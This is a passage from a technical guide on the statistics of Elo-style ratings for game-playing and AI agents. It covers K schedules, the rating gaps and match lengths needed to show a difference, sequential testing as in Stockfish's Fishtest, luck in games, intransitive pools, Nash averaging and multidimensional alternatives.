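A rating curve flattens when the rating reaches the agent's skill level, but it also flattens when K becomes small, and the two cases look the same on a chart.

The Squava programs show how this can mislead. Their author ran the rating program three times, for 400 games each, and judged that the relative positions had stabilised by about game 150. Two of the programs use the same search method, alpha-beta, but one evaluates positions better. In a separate tournament, the better version beat the other by 493 games to 307. Fitting ratings to all 4,800 games of that tournament at once puts it about 58 points ahead. The three rating runs put it 47 points ahead, 14 points behind and 20 points ahead.

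The second run therefore ended with the two programs in the wrong order. By then each had played about 200 games, and its K was below 4. Luck alone can easily produce this result, because even a batch fit to 200 games per program leaves an error of 25 to 30 points in each rating. A larger K would not have made the ratings more accurate, but the rating curves would have kept moving, which would have made the uncertainty visible.

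Some schedules make ratings settle whether or not they are accurate. *LigBench* (2026) scores research ideas from language models on a scale of 0 to 5. A language model compares each idea with published papers, and an Elo-style update changes the idea's score after every comparison. K starts at 0.5 and falls by 5% each time, so its values sum to 10. Because this sum is finite, the schedule fails the first of the two conditions. The appendix presents a proof that the scores converge to the true ones, but a finite sum guarantees only that the scores stop changing, which can happen at the wrong values.

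In even comparisons, the sum is large enough to remove about 98% of the starting error on average. If the idea wins ten comparisons out of eleven, more than a quarter of the error remains. The procedure also pulls the score toward the middle of the scale after every update, so a 4 becomes 3.84 even when the comparison itself would leave it unchanged. Without the stopping rule, every score would eventually drift to 2.5.

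In the benchmark's own tests, scores settled sooner when K shrank faster, but they were less accurate. When K fell by 10% per comparison, scores settled after 18.7 comparisons on average, with a mean error of 0.271. At 5%, they took 22.3 comparisons and the error was 0.251. At 2%, they took 31.6 and the error was 0.249.

A small K also slows a rating's recovery from later changes. Suppose an agent has played 1,000 even games under the $695/n$ schedule and its rating then becomes 100 points wrong, perhaps because a company altered a hosted model or because newcomers brought extra points into the pool and raised everyone else's ratings. Under this schedule, every past game counts as much as a new one, so halving the error takes another 1,000 games, compared with about 30 when K is fixed at 16.

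In a pool that doesn't change, veterans with a small K can help keep the scale steady. When one of them plays a newcomer with a large K, the newcomer's rating changes a lot and the veteran's barely changes, so the scale stays steady if the veterans' ratings are accurate. But if those ratings are wrong, the newcomers' ratings settle at levels that are wrong by a similar amount.

One remedy is to raise a rating's uncertainty (RD) again when results don't fit. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* does this when a player's score for a month is more than 1.96 standard deviations above expectation. In a worked example, a player rated 2075 with an RD of 120 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated between 2250 and 2300. Raising the RD to 153 before rating the games again gives a new rating of 2330 instead of 2265. The rule is meant for players who are improving quickly, so it applies only to unusually good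 results and doesn't raise the RD of an agent whose rating has settled too high.

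## How large must a rating gap be to show that one agent is stronger?

The gap needed depends on how the ratings were computed. After a direct match of 185 games, a gap of 50 points is reasonable evidence that the higher-rated agent is stronger, and a smaller gap would be enough after a longer match. Between two online ratings with K = 16, the gap has to be about 100 points. Playing more games doesn't lower that figure, because each new result partly overwrites the old ones.

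### Evidence from a direct match

Suppose two agents play N games without draws, and A wins a share $p$ of them. Turning the expected-score formula around gives the rating gap that fits this result:

$$d = s \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The share $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A small change in $p$ changes the gap by $s/(p(1-p))$ times as much, so the standard error of the gap is

$$SE(d) = \frac{s}{p(1-p)}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

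For nearly equal agents this is about $347/\sqrt{N}$ points.

By the usual 95% standard, A's score must be at least 1.96 standard errors above one half. For a small gap of $d$ Elo points, this takes about $(681/d)^2$ games, so halving the gap quadruples the number of games needed.

| True gap | Expected score | Games needed at 95% | Games for an 80% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.514 | 4,600 | 9,500 |
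| 20 | 0.529 | 1,150 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 185 | 375 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 45 | 90 |

The third column gives the match length at which an average result just reaches the standard. Half of all matches go worse than average, so a match of that length fails to show a real gap about half the time. Raising the chance of detecting the gap to 80% takes roughly twice as many games.

These figures are for one pair of agents chosen in advance. Seven agents form 21 pairs, and if all seven were equally strong, about one pair would still pass a 95% test by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance for error by the number of pairs. *AnyRank* (2026), which ranks control programs for robots, notes that this can make real differences much harder to detect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. The correction multiplies the games needed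 per pair by about 2.4 for seven agents and by about five for a hundred.

### Evidence from online ratings

After many games at constant K, each online rating has noise variance $sK/2$. The variances of two ratings add, so the gap between them has variance $sK$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{sK}$.

| K | Typical noise in a gap, $\sqrt{sK}$ | Gap needed at 95% | Even direct match that is equally precise |
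|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 points | 82 points | 69 games |
| 16 | 53 | 103 | 43 |
| 20 | 59 | 116 | 35 |
| 32 | 75 | 146 | 22 |
| 40 | 83 | 163 | 17 |
| 60 | 102 | 200 | 12 |

The last column comes from setting $347/\sqrt{N}$ equal to $\sqrt{sK}$, which gives $N = 4s/K$, the same as the time constant for even matches. At K = 16, the gap between two final ratings is therefore only as informative as a 43-game match, even if both agents have played 50,000 games.

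If one agent is truly 50 points better than another, its online rating at K = 16 will be lower about 17% of the time. This happens 35% of the time for a true gap of 20 points and 3% of the time for a gap of 100. Averaging the ratings over time or fitting them to the whole record of games avoids most of this noise.

Szczecinski suggests requiring a gap of at least $\sqrt{sK}$ to call one player better, which corresponds to 84% confidence. Half that gap corresponds to 69%. For K = 20, his paper gives a threshold of 90 points, but the formula gives 59.

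The 84% figure also holds only if the agents' true ratings are far more spread out than the noise. In a pool of similar agents, a large measured gap is more likely to be due to luck. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 50 points and K is 16, a measured gap of 53 points gives about 79% confidence instead of 84%.

### The Ludo bots

The seven bots in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* finished in four tiers. The smallest gap between bots in different tiers is 218 points, between Limited Information and the lower-rated Random. That is about four times the online noise at K = 16, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. Full Information, the lowest-rated of the three strongest bots, finished 378 points above Naive, about seven times the noise.

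Far fewer than 184,000 games would have been enough to show this. If the final ratings are about right, a top bot scores 0.90 against a middle one, and a direct match of 12 games has a 90% chance of showing the difference at the 95% level. A middle bot scores about 0.79 against Random, and a 25-game match has an 85% chance of showing that difference. The claim that the ratings separate strong strategies from weak ones is therefore sound, but strategies this unequal are easy to separate.

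The top three agents finished within 8 points of one another, but the noise in each gap is about 53 points, so their order doesn't show which is strongest.

The games contained more information than that. With even pairings, each pair of bots met about 8,760 times, so the head-to-head results alone estimate the gap between two top bots with a standard error of 3.7 points. A batch fit that also used their games against the other bots would reduce the error to about 2.7 points if the Bradley–Terry model holds, which is small enough to detect a gap of 5 or 6 points.

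The near-tie is closer than one would expect even from equally strong bots. With online ratings at K = 16, three such bots would typically finish about 60 points apart from first to third, and would finish within 8 points only about once in 80 tries. This may be a coincidence, or Maitra and co-authors may have smoothed or averaged the final ratings, though the paper doesn't mention doing so. Either way, the closeness of the three ratings doesn't show that they are precise.

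### One lead at three values of K

The Generals.io agent shows how much K matters when the competition is closer. Straka and colleagues collected all 173,776 usable ranked games that 14,616 players played on the ladder in two months. For each of three values of K, they started every player at 1500 and went through the games once in order.

| K | Agent's rating | Lead over the best other player | Chance that another player is rated as high | Same, among players with at least 100 games |
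|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2003 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2128 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 2305 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

Every row uses the same games and shows a lead of about the same size, but the evidence ranges from strong to weak. Online noise explains a good part of this difference. According to the formula, the noise in a gap rises from 42 points at K = 10 to 83 at K = 40, so the lead falls from 3.7 times the noise to 1.9 times.

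Straka and colleagues estimated the chances with a bootstrap that resamples whole days. They grouped the games into 62 calendar days. For each of 20,000 replays, they drew 62 days at random with replacement, put the selected games in their original order, with copies of the same game next to each other, and recomputed every rating from a starting value of 1500. The chance in the table is the share of replays in which at least one other player's final rating equalled or exceeded the agent's.

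Drawing whole days keeps linked games together. A player may meet the same opponent several times in an evening or have a bad day, so treating each game as independent could make the ratings look more certain than they are.

The comparison also uses the agent's highest-rated rival in each replay, who may not be the runner-up in the real data. With more than 14,000 rivals, somebody is usually on a lucky run. At K = 20, the top rival in 43% of replays was a player with between 50 and 100 games and a good stretch of results. The chances in the table are therefore higher than they would be against a single fixed rival, for which the noise formula gives about 1% for a lead of 137 points at K = 20.

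A small K favours an agent that has played many games, so the result at K = 10, which looks the most convincing, may partly reflect the agent's 1,147 games. No other player in the top ten had more than 403. At K = 10 the time constant is at least 69 games, so a strong rival with 75 games would still have about a third or more of its starting error left, and some rivals may therefore be underrated. At K = 40, rivals' ratings reach the right level quickly, but lucky runs push some of them too high.

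The researchers acknowledge that the bootstrap doesn't account for dependence between games on different days, errors in the Elo model, or their having chosen the period and the analysis afterwards. They also tried OpenSkill, a rating system related to TrueSkill that tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating. Among players with at least 100 games, the estimated chance that somebody else was at least as strong as the agent was between 0.7% and 2.3%. When they let the uncertainty grow while a player was inactive, that chance rose to between 28% and 35%, although the agent still ranked first.

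Direct results avoid most of these problems. The agent beat Mithraaaa, one of the two highest-rated humans, by 189 games to 67, a gap of 180 points, give or take 48 by the standard-error formula. It beat the other, shimatetsu, by 32 to 18, a gap of 100 points, give or take 100. Fifty games are barely enough to show a gap of that size, in line with the table for direct matches.

### Predictions from noisy ratings

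Noise also makes the gaps between settled ratings too wide on average, because the higher of two ratings is more likely to be an overestimate and the lower one an underestimate. A good prediction therefore has to be closer to 0.5 than the one the Elo formula gives.

Szczecinski works out how much closer. Let $v$ be the noise variance of a rating and $v_\theta$ the variance of the true ratings in the pool. Predictions should use the scale $\beta s$ in place of $s$, where

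$$\beta = a\sqrt{1 + \frac{2v}{a\,(1.6\,s)^2}}, \qquad a = 1 + \frac{v}{v_\theta}$$

Dividing the measured gap by $a$ gives the best guess of the true gap. The square root allows for the uncertainty that remains around that guess, which flattens the predictions a little more. (The 1.6 comes from approximating the logistic curve with a bell-shaped distribution.)

For Szczecinski's simulated league, the formula gives $\beta = 1.14$ at K = 20 and 1.41 at K = 60, close to the fitted values of 1.13 and 1.45. With the fitted values, a 200-point lead means an expected score of 0.735 at K = 20 and 0.69 at K = 60, instead of the 0.76 given by the standard Elo formula.

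At K = 20, this made no noticeable difference to the average log loss of the predictions. At K = 60 the correction helped, cutting the loss from 0.62 to 0.60, where always predicting 0.5 would score 0.69. Szczecinski also cites a 2011 analysis of chess by Jeff Sonas, which found that the scale had to be about 25% wider than the official one to match actual results. Sonas did not explain the difference, but noise in the ratings is a likely cause.

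The correction changes the predictions but not the order of the agents. It also shouldn't be applied in the update rule, because a wider scale there would stretch all the ratings without fixing the problem.

### Luck in the game

Dice and cards make gaps smaller, and small gaps take many games to detect. Suppose a coin flip replaces the result in a fraction $c$ of games. The stronger agent's expected score then moves closer to one half:

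$$E' - \tfrac12 = (1-c)\left(E - \tfrac12\right)$$

If coin flips decide half of the games, a small rating gap shrinks by half, and showing that one agent is stronger takes four times as many games. If they decide three-quarters of the games, it takes sixteen times as many.

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, used this idea to compare real games. For each game, they chose the K that best predicted its results, rated all the players, and measured the spread of ratings among those with at least 25 matches. They also made an artificial game, "50%-chess", by replacing half of the results in a large chess database with random ones. The last column below applies the formula for direct matches, which ignores draws, to their figures.

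| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Games until that player is ahead with a 75% chance | Games to show the gap at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 172 | 0.729 | 3 | 15 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 0.564 | 27 | 230 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 0.536 | 89 | 750 |
| Poker, two players | 23 | 0.533 | 105 | 880 |
| Crazy Eights, two players | 15 | 0.522 | 239 | 2,000 |

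A "game" of poker here is a two-player tournament that lasts until one player has all the chips. Showing that one player is a standard deviation better than another takes about 60 times as many games in poker as in chess. A 75% chance of being ahead is a much weaker standard, since even equal players each have a 50% chance of being ahead after an odd number of games. Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker*, a press release about the study, misstates this figure by calling the better player "75 per cent more likely" to be ahead.

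Ratings in 50%-chess are spread only about a quarter as widely as in chess, although we would expect about half from the coin-flip argument. One likely reason is that K should be smaller when results are noisier, which keeps players with short records closer to their starting rating. The standard deviations therefore probably exaggerate the effect of luck somewhat.

Rating gaps depend on which agents play. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) finds that smart strategies have a substantial advantage in Ludo, and the best Ludo bots easily beat the Naive bot despite the dice. Luck matters most when the agents are similar in skill.

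Subtracting some of the luck from the results can reduce the number of games needed. In poker, the chance of each card is known, so an evaluator can estimate how much a card improved an agent's prospects compared with the average card, and deduct that amount from its winnings. The same correction works for the agent's own random choices if the agent reveals their probabilities. The corrections average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't favour any agent, but better estimates remove more of the noise.

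Li, Chen and Huang (*AV-AIVAT*, 2026) tested this method on 71,439 hands played by 15 set-ups of language-model agents. The corrections reduced the variance of the winnings by a median factor of 54. Without them, estimating the agents' average winnings to within one big blind, the larger of poker's two forced bets, took a median of 74 times as many hands.

The factor of 74 comes from a statistical method that is only approximately valid when the number of hands is limited. With a method that guarantees its error rate, the median saving was a factor of 1.37. The exact method has to allow for the largest possible win or loss, which in no-limit poker is so large that it cancels most of the benefit of the lower variance.

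### Stopping a match early

Nobody knows in advance how large the gap between two agents is, so it is hard to choose how many games to play. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant breaks the 95% guarantee, because each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard whose operators watched an ordinary 95% interval and stopped at the first favourable result. When there was no real difference, the operators declared one 61% of the time.

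Sequential tests solve this problem by setting stricter stopping rules in advance. Chess engine developers use these tests routinely because the improvements they look for are tiny. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how developers test changes to Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. They use a form of the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which compares the hypothesis that the new version is ahead by $e_0$ points with the hypothesis that it is ahead by $e_1$.

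As results come in, the system calculates the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), the logarithm of how much more likely the results are under $e_1$ than under $e_0$. The change passes if the LLR reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. These limits are $\pm\ln(0.95/0.05)$, and they keep the chance of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%. After N games with a measured lead of $\hat e$, the LLR is approximately

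$$LLR \approx \frac{N\,(e_1 - e_0)}{4s^2}\left(\hat e - \frac{e_0+e_1}{2}\right)$$

The lead is measured in normalized Elo, which is the average score above one half, divided by the standard deviation of a single game's result and multiplied by 347. When agents are nearly equal and no games are drawn, this is the ordinary rating gap. With many draws, results vary less, so the same rating gap gives a larger normalized lead. The number of games a test takes then depends only on the bounds and the normalized lead, whatever the draw rate.

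Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a developer who wanted to remove some code. The change only had to avoid weakening the engine, so the bounds were −1.75 and 0.25. It passed a test with fast games after 38,008 games (10,234 wins, 10,021 losses and 17,753 draws), then a second test with longer games after 91,232 games. The normalized leads were 3.9 and 1.2 points, and the formula reproduces the LLRs in the log, 2.95 and 2.94.

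Passing these tests does not show that the new version was better. In the longer test, the new version had a normalized lead of 1.2 points with a standard error of about 1.15, so the two versions could easily have been equally strong.

Fishtest also scores games in pairs. Each engine plays the same opening once with each colour, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. In the test with fast games, scoring by pairs gives less than half the variance of treating the games as independent. Together with the draws, this makes each game about four times as informative as an evenly matched game that always has a winner.

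The number of games a sequential test saves depends on the true gap. For ordinary improvements in fast games, Stockfish uses bounds of 0 and 2 points. A fixed-length match with the same error rates would need about 327,000 games. By the same approximation, the sequential test takes an average of 160,000 games if the true lead is 0 or 2 points, but 262,000 if it is 1, halfway between the bounds. A change worth 6 points would pass after about 36,000 games. An individual test can still run longer than the fixed-length match.

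Few projects need to detect such small gains. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends bounds of 0 and 5 for engines in the top 200, and 0 and 10 for weaker ones. Setting the bounds five times as far apart cuts the number of games by a factor of 25, so the test with 0 and 10 averages about 6,400 games when the true lead equals either bound.

Badly chosen bounds can make a test run longer than necessary even when the gap is obvious. In a 2013 forum thread, the chess-engine developer Larry Kaufman described a match between two versions of the Komodo engine, one of which searched a move deeper. He used Stockfish's bounds at the time, −1.5 and 4.5, and the test stopped only after 273 games, with 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws. That is a lead of about 160 rating points, more than ten standard errors from zero. Some 20 games would normally have been enough to show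 it. Linscott, in *sprt and margin of error*, replied that the settings were meant for small improvements and that a test for gaps of 60 or 70 points would need different ones.

When the number of trials is limited, a researcher can also use the method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which compares two robot-control programs by how often they succeed at a task. The researcher sets the maximum, and the method calculates rules for when to stop testing that are close to the best possible for that limit.

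A sequential test can show whether one agent is stronger, but the lead when it stops is a biased estimate of the rating gap. Tests that pass tend to stop during a lucky run, which makes the gap look too large. Fishtest therefore uses a separate formula to estimate the gap after a test ends.

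## When can one rating put strategies in the wrong order?

One rating can put strategies in the wrong order when an agent's chances of winning depend on its opponent's style as well as its opponent's strength. Playing more games reduces the noise but doesn't fix this, because the ratings settle at values that depend on which agents are in the pool and how often each pair plays.

### Three agents in a circle

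Suppose agent A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. Each agent averages a 50% win rate, so a batch fit gives all three the same rating. The Elo formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although the actual rate is always 90% or 10%.

Now add an exact copy of C, and let every pair play equally often.

| Agent | Score against A | Score against B | Score against each C | Average score | Fitted rating relative to C |
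|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.90 | 0.63 | +72 |
| C, and its copy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.37 | −72 |

B now leads A by 144 points, so the formula predicts that B wins 70% of their games, but B wins 10%. The agents haven't changed, but the pool contains one more opponent that B beats and A loses to. As the number of copies grows, B's lead over A approaches 763 points.

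Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) warn in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that such copies can distort training methods that use Elo ratings to choose which agents to develop further. They also describe a circle among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70% of its games against a version with a policy network, which won all its games against the program Zen. Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version.

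Any ranking of these three must get at least one pair wrong. The Elo ratings, fitted to eight programs, got two wrong by ranking the policy network first and the value network second. Swapping those two would have left one error.

### Long-run ratings depend on the schedule

Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if the log-odds cancel around every group of three agents:

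$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} + \ln\frac{p_{jk}}{p_{kj}} + \ln\frac{p_{ki}}{p_{ik}} = 0$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the chance that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. In the 90% circle the sum is 6.6.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, study what happens when this condition fails. They fix each pair's win probabilities and the schedule, meaning the chance that each pair plays the next game. If the games connect the whole pool, exactly one set of ratings with a given total leaves every agent neither gaining nor losing points on average. Elo therefore still has a definite set of ratings to settle around, even when its model is false. But if the log-odds don't cancel, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

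The proof uses schedules that leave out enough pairings to break every loop. In the 90% circle, for example, an organiser could put any of the three strategies first by leaving out one pairing. If A and C never meet, A comes first, because A's rating settles 382 points above B's and B's settles 382 above C's. If A and B never meet, B comes first, and if B and C never meet, C does.

Hamilton and colleagues also propose a measure of how far a pool departs from a single scale. They put the log-odds of every pairing in a table and average each agent's row. The differences between those averages form the transitive part of the table, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. The measure is

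$$I = \frac{1 + \lVert\text{cyclic part}\rVert}{1 + \lVert\text{transitive part}\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. They call a pool effectively intransitive when $I$ is above 1.

For the 90% circle, $I$ is 6.4. Adding the copy of C lowers it to 2.4, even though the pool still contains the same three strategies. The measure is therefore itself sensitive to copies. It also needs a win rate for every pair. In simulations of rock, paper, scissors, a close estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair, though a rough one took far fewer. Software agents can often play that many games, but people rarely do.

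### Wrong orders without a circle

A rating can also put agents in the wrong order when they have a clear one. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a case with three players in which the first beats both others narrowly and the second beats the third heavily. Suppose the first wins 60% of its games against each of the others, and the second wins 90% against the third. The first player should rank first, but its average score is 0.60 and the second player's is 0.65, so a batch fit puts the second player about 25 points ahead.

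*Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, by Tang, Wang and Jin, proves that if all pairs play equally often, the fitted Elo ratings rank agents exactly as their average scores do. In the example, Elo therefore puts the top two players in the wrong order whenever the first player's win rate is below $(1+\delta)/3$, where $\delta$ is the second player's win rate against the third.

The Ludo bots come close to this pattern. In Banerjee and Mukherjee's 16-turn games, Responsible Pair won about 56% against Aggressive, counting every game Aggressive didn't win as a win for Responsible Pair. But Aggressive beat Naive in 97.1% of their games, while Responsible Pair beat Naive in only 83.6%. The table shows a batch fit to those win rates, with all pairs playing equally often.

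| Pool | Higher-rated bot | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive and Responsible Pair | Responsible Pair | 39 points |
| The same two and Naive | Aggressive | 7 |
| The same two and ten copies of Naive | Aggressive | 167 |
| The same two and a very large number of copies of Naive | Aggressive | approaching 327 |

The 7-point lead is only about twice its standard error, but the change from the first row to the last is far too large to be due to chance. Whether Aggressive looks better than Responsible Pair depends on how many weak opponents the pool contains.

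Average scores put agents in the right order under strong stochastic transitivity, which means that whenever one agent ranks above another, it does at least as well as the other against every opponent. Tang and his co-authors show that, under this condition, a batch fit recovers the right order if all pairs play equally often and there are enough games.

Other schedules can still produce the wrong order. Suppose agent 1 beats agents 2 and 3 in 60% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 60%, agent 3 beats agent 4 in 60%, and agents 1 and 2 each beat agent 4 in 90%. The condition holds, and the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4. If the only games are 1 against 3, 3 against 4, and 2 against 4, agent 1's rating settles 141 points above agent 4's, and agent 2's settles 382 points above agent 4's. Agent 2 is therefore rated 241 points above agent 1, although agent 1 would win 60% of their games.

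### Pools without a common scale

A bot's rating also depends on which other bots are in the pool, even when the order is right. In *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, the Ludo bots' final ratings average about 1,000, which is probably where they started. The 940 points that Defeat Seeking lost therefore went to the other six bots, an average of 157 each.

Responsible Pair finished at 1393. With the same play, it would have finished at about 1236 if Defeat Seeking had not been in the pool, and at about 1510 if the pool had held a second copy of Defeat Seeking, assuming the gaps between the other bots stayed the same.

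For the same reason, ratings from two pools that share no opponents are not comparable. A pool of random movers and a pool of expert programs could both start at 1000 and average 1000 forever. Wise notes that this happens during self-play training, because each generation wins about half its games against its contemporaries, however strong it has become.

Agents that play in both pools can link the pools' ratings. If an agent rated 1320 wins 67.5% of its games against an old population and 42.3% against a new one, the Elo formula gives the old population a rating of about 1193 and the new one 1374, an improvement of 181 points. Wise also suggests giving a set of hand-written scripts a permanent rating of 1000. The first generation of agents gets its ratings from games against the scripts, and its best members then serve as fixed opponents for the next generation.

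Comparing players through shared opponents is only as reliable as the Elo model. Wise imagines three Go players, Alice, Bob and Carol, who each have different strengths in three areas of the game. A player wins by doing better in at least two areas. Alice beats Bob 73% of the time, Bob beats Carol 73% of the time, and Carol beats Alice 73% of the time. If Alice retired before Carol began playing, only Bob would link their ratings. Alice would be rated 343 points above Carol, even though Carol would beat her 73% of the time, which corresponds to Carol being 172 points stronger.

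### Games with unequal sides

In many games, one side has an advantage, so ratings can be misleading when agents don't play each side equally often. Suppose agent A is 100 points stronger than B, and the better side gives a 200-point advantage. A will appear 300 points stronger than B if A always plays the better side, but 100 points weaker if B always does.

Having the agents swap sides restores the right order, but it shrinks the gap. A then scores 0.85 from the better side and 0.36 from the worse one, an average of 0.60, which corresponds to a lead of only 74 points. Adding the side's advantage $h$ to the formula avoids this:

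$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B + h)/400}}$$

Here $h$ is positive when A has the better side and negative when B does. In the Ludo simulation, the regression intercept of −0.13 corresponds to a disadvantage of about 23 points for the bot that moved first.

A single $h$ isn't enough if some agents are especially good at one side. In another of Wise's examples, agent X plays both sides at 1200, while agent Y plays Red at 1100 and Blue at 1400. Y beats X 76% of the time as Blue and 36% as Red. With random sides, Y scores 0.56 overall, which corresponds to a rating of 1242. An agent that plays both sides at 1250 would therefore rank above Y if sides were random, but below Y if Y usually played Blue.

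Wise's revised rating system for software agents distinguishes a contest (a game as played) from a comparison (the result used to calculate ratings). In a game with unequal sides, the organiser may have to rearrange the results so that every comparison is fair. The system then fits all the ratings at once.

It also gives each rating an error with two parts. If $R_i - R_j$ is the fitted gap between two agents, $A_{ij}$ the gap that their own games indicate, and $\sigma_{ij}$ the sampling error in $A_{ij}$, then

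$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j\left[(R_i - R_j - A_{ij})^2 + \sigma_{ij}^2\right]$$

where $N_i$ is the number of opponents that agent $i$ has met. The second term shrinks as the agents play more games. The first, which Wise calls structural uncertainty, does not. In the 90% circle, it is 382 points for every agent, even after a million games.

Wise tested the batch fit on 40,000 simulated games among 200 agents in ten generations. Each agent's Red and Blue levels could differ by up to 400 points. The fitted ratings correlated at more than 99.7% with the agents' average levels, with a typical error of 46 points. The correlation was high largely because the simulation raised average strength by 150 points per generation. An error of 46 points could still put agents of similar strength in the wrong order.

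### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a rating that copies can't change. Imagine two people who each choose an agent to play for them, and who may choose at random with any weights they like. Each wants the highest possible log-odds of winning. In equilibrium, both use a mixture of agents that no other choice can beat on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's rating is then its average log-odds against an opponent drawn from that mixture:

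$$n_i = \sum_j w_j \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of agent $j$.

In the 90% circle, Nash averaging gives each agent a weight of one third and a rating of zero. When a copy of C joins, the two Cs get a weight of one sixth each, and all four ratings are still zero. If the Elo model is exactly right, the strongest agent gets all the weight, and the gaps between ratings are the same as in Elo.

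The method can fail to separate weaker players. In the example where the first player wins 60% of its games against each of the others, that player gets all the weight and correctly comes first. But the other two tie, even though one beats the other 90% of the time, because only their results against the first player count.

Small changes in the data can also change the ratings a lot. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of games, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are almost even. If agent 1 wins slightly less than half its games against agent 3, the three agents form a cycle and get equal ratings. If it wins slightly more than half, agent 2 drops about 260 points below agent 1. A little luck in the games between agents 1 and 3 can therefore decide agent 2's rating, even though agent 2 didn't play in them.

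Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump in this way. They add that the method depends on a diverse set of agents, is adversarial, and doesn't let the user choose the weights. When they applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with the games as opponents, human players tied with the best programs. Ties at the top are normal because every agent with a positive weight gets the same rating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the result may depend on only a few tasks, even when there is plenty of data.

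*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents. The method gave positive weight to three of ten trained teams, and the results among those three were intransitive. The first won or drew 59.7% of its games against the second, and the second won or drew 71.1% against the third. Because these figures include draws, they overstate how often each team beat the next.

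Voting methods are another alternative when agents perform many tasks. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) explains that each of 57 Atari games can act as a voter that ranks the agents by score, and a voting rule then combines the rankings.

### More than one number per agent

Other replacements keep the Elo formula but give each agent extra numbers to describe its style. The simplest version of multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which Balduzzi and colleagues also introduced, predicts

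$$p_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $r$ is an ordinary rating in units of $s$, and $a$ and $b$ describe style. On the eight Go programs, it lowered the log loss from 1.41 to 1.27 and picked the likely winner in all three pairings of the circle. A closer fit was to be expected with three numbers per program and only 28 pairings. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, copies can still manipulate mElo.

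Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and use two numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(u_i v_j - v_i u_j) = \sigma\left(v_i v_j\left[\frac{u_i}{v_i} - \frac{u_j}{v_j}\right]\right)$$

If every $v$ is positive, the ratio $u/v$ is an agent's strength, and the stronger agent is the favourite. $v$ is called the agent's consistency, because a larger $v$ makes it more likely to beat weaker agents and lose to stronger ones. With Ludo's 16-turn results, this model puts Responsible Pair just above Aggressive in strength. One solution that reproduces all three win rates gives Aggressive 2.3 times the consistency of the other two bots. The model can fit any three agents perfectly, so this fit doesn't test it.

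They prove that a model of this form is always either fully transitive or fully cyclic, apart from borderline cases. Any table of log-odds is a sum of such models, of which at most one is transitive. They tested the method by hiding 20% of the entries in tables of win rates from many games and predicting them. On average, the new method did better than Elo, and better than mElo with fewer numbers per agent. The gains were largest in games with strong cycles, such as Blotto and a small version of poker. In tables of pure noise, extra numbers per agent made the predictions worse.

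### The case for keeping Elo

Tang, Wang and Jin agree that the Elo model is usually false. They tested it on eight data sets, from tennis results to votes on language models, and rejected it on all eight. They fitted ratings to half of each data set, then checked whether adding those ratings as extra variables improved a new Elo fit to the other half, which they would not do if the model were true. For the language models, they used a different set of extra variables.

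Elo nevertheless often predicted the next result better than more flexible methods. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better. "Several numbers" is an mElo-type method, and "pair record" uses only the past results between the two players. The second column shows the number of games divided by the number of possible pairs.

| Data | Games per possible pair | Elo | TrueSkill | Several numbers | Pair record |
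|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.002 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 0.007 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Online chess | 0.0007 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 | – |
| Online Go | 0.0001 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.637 | – |
| Chatbot Arena | 181 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Hearthstone decks | 178 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.685 |

Their explanation divides a method's total loss into two parts:

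$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss of the best fixed model in hindsight} + \text{regret}$$

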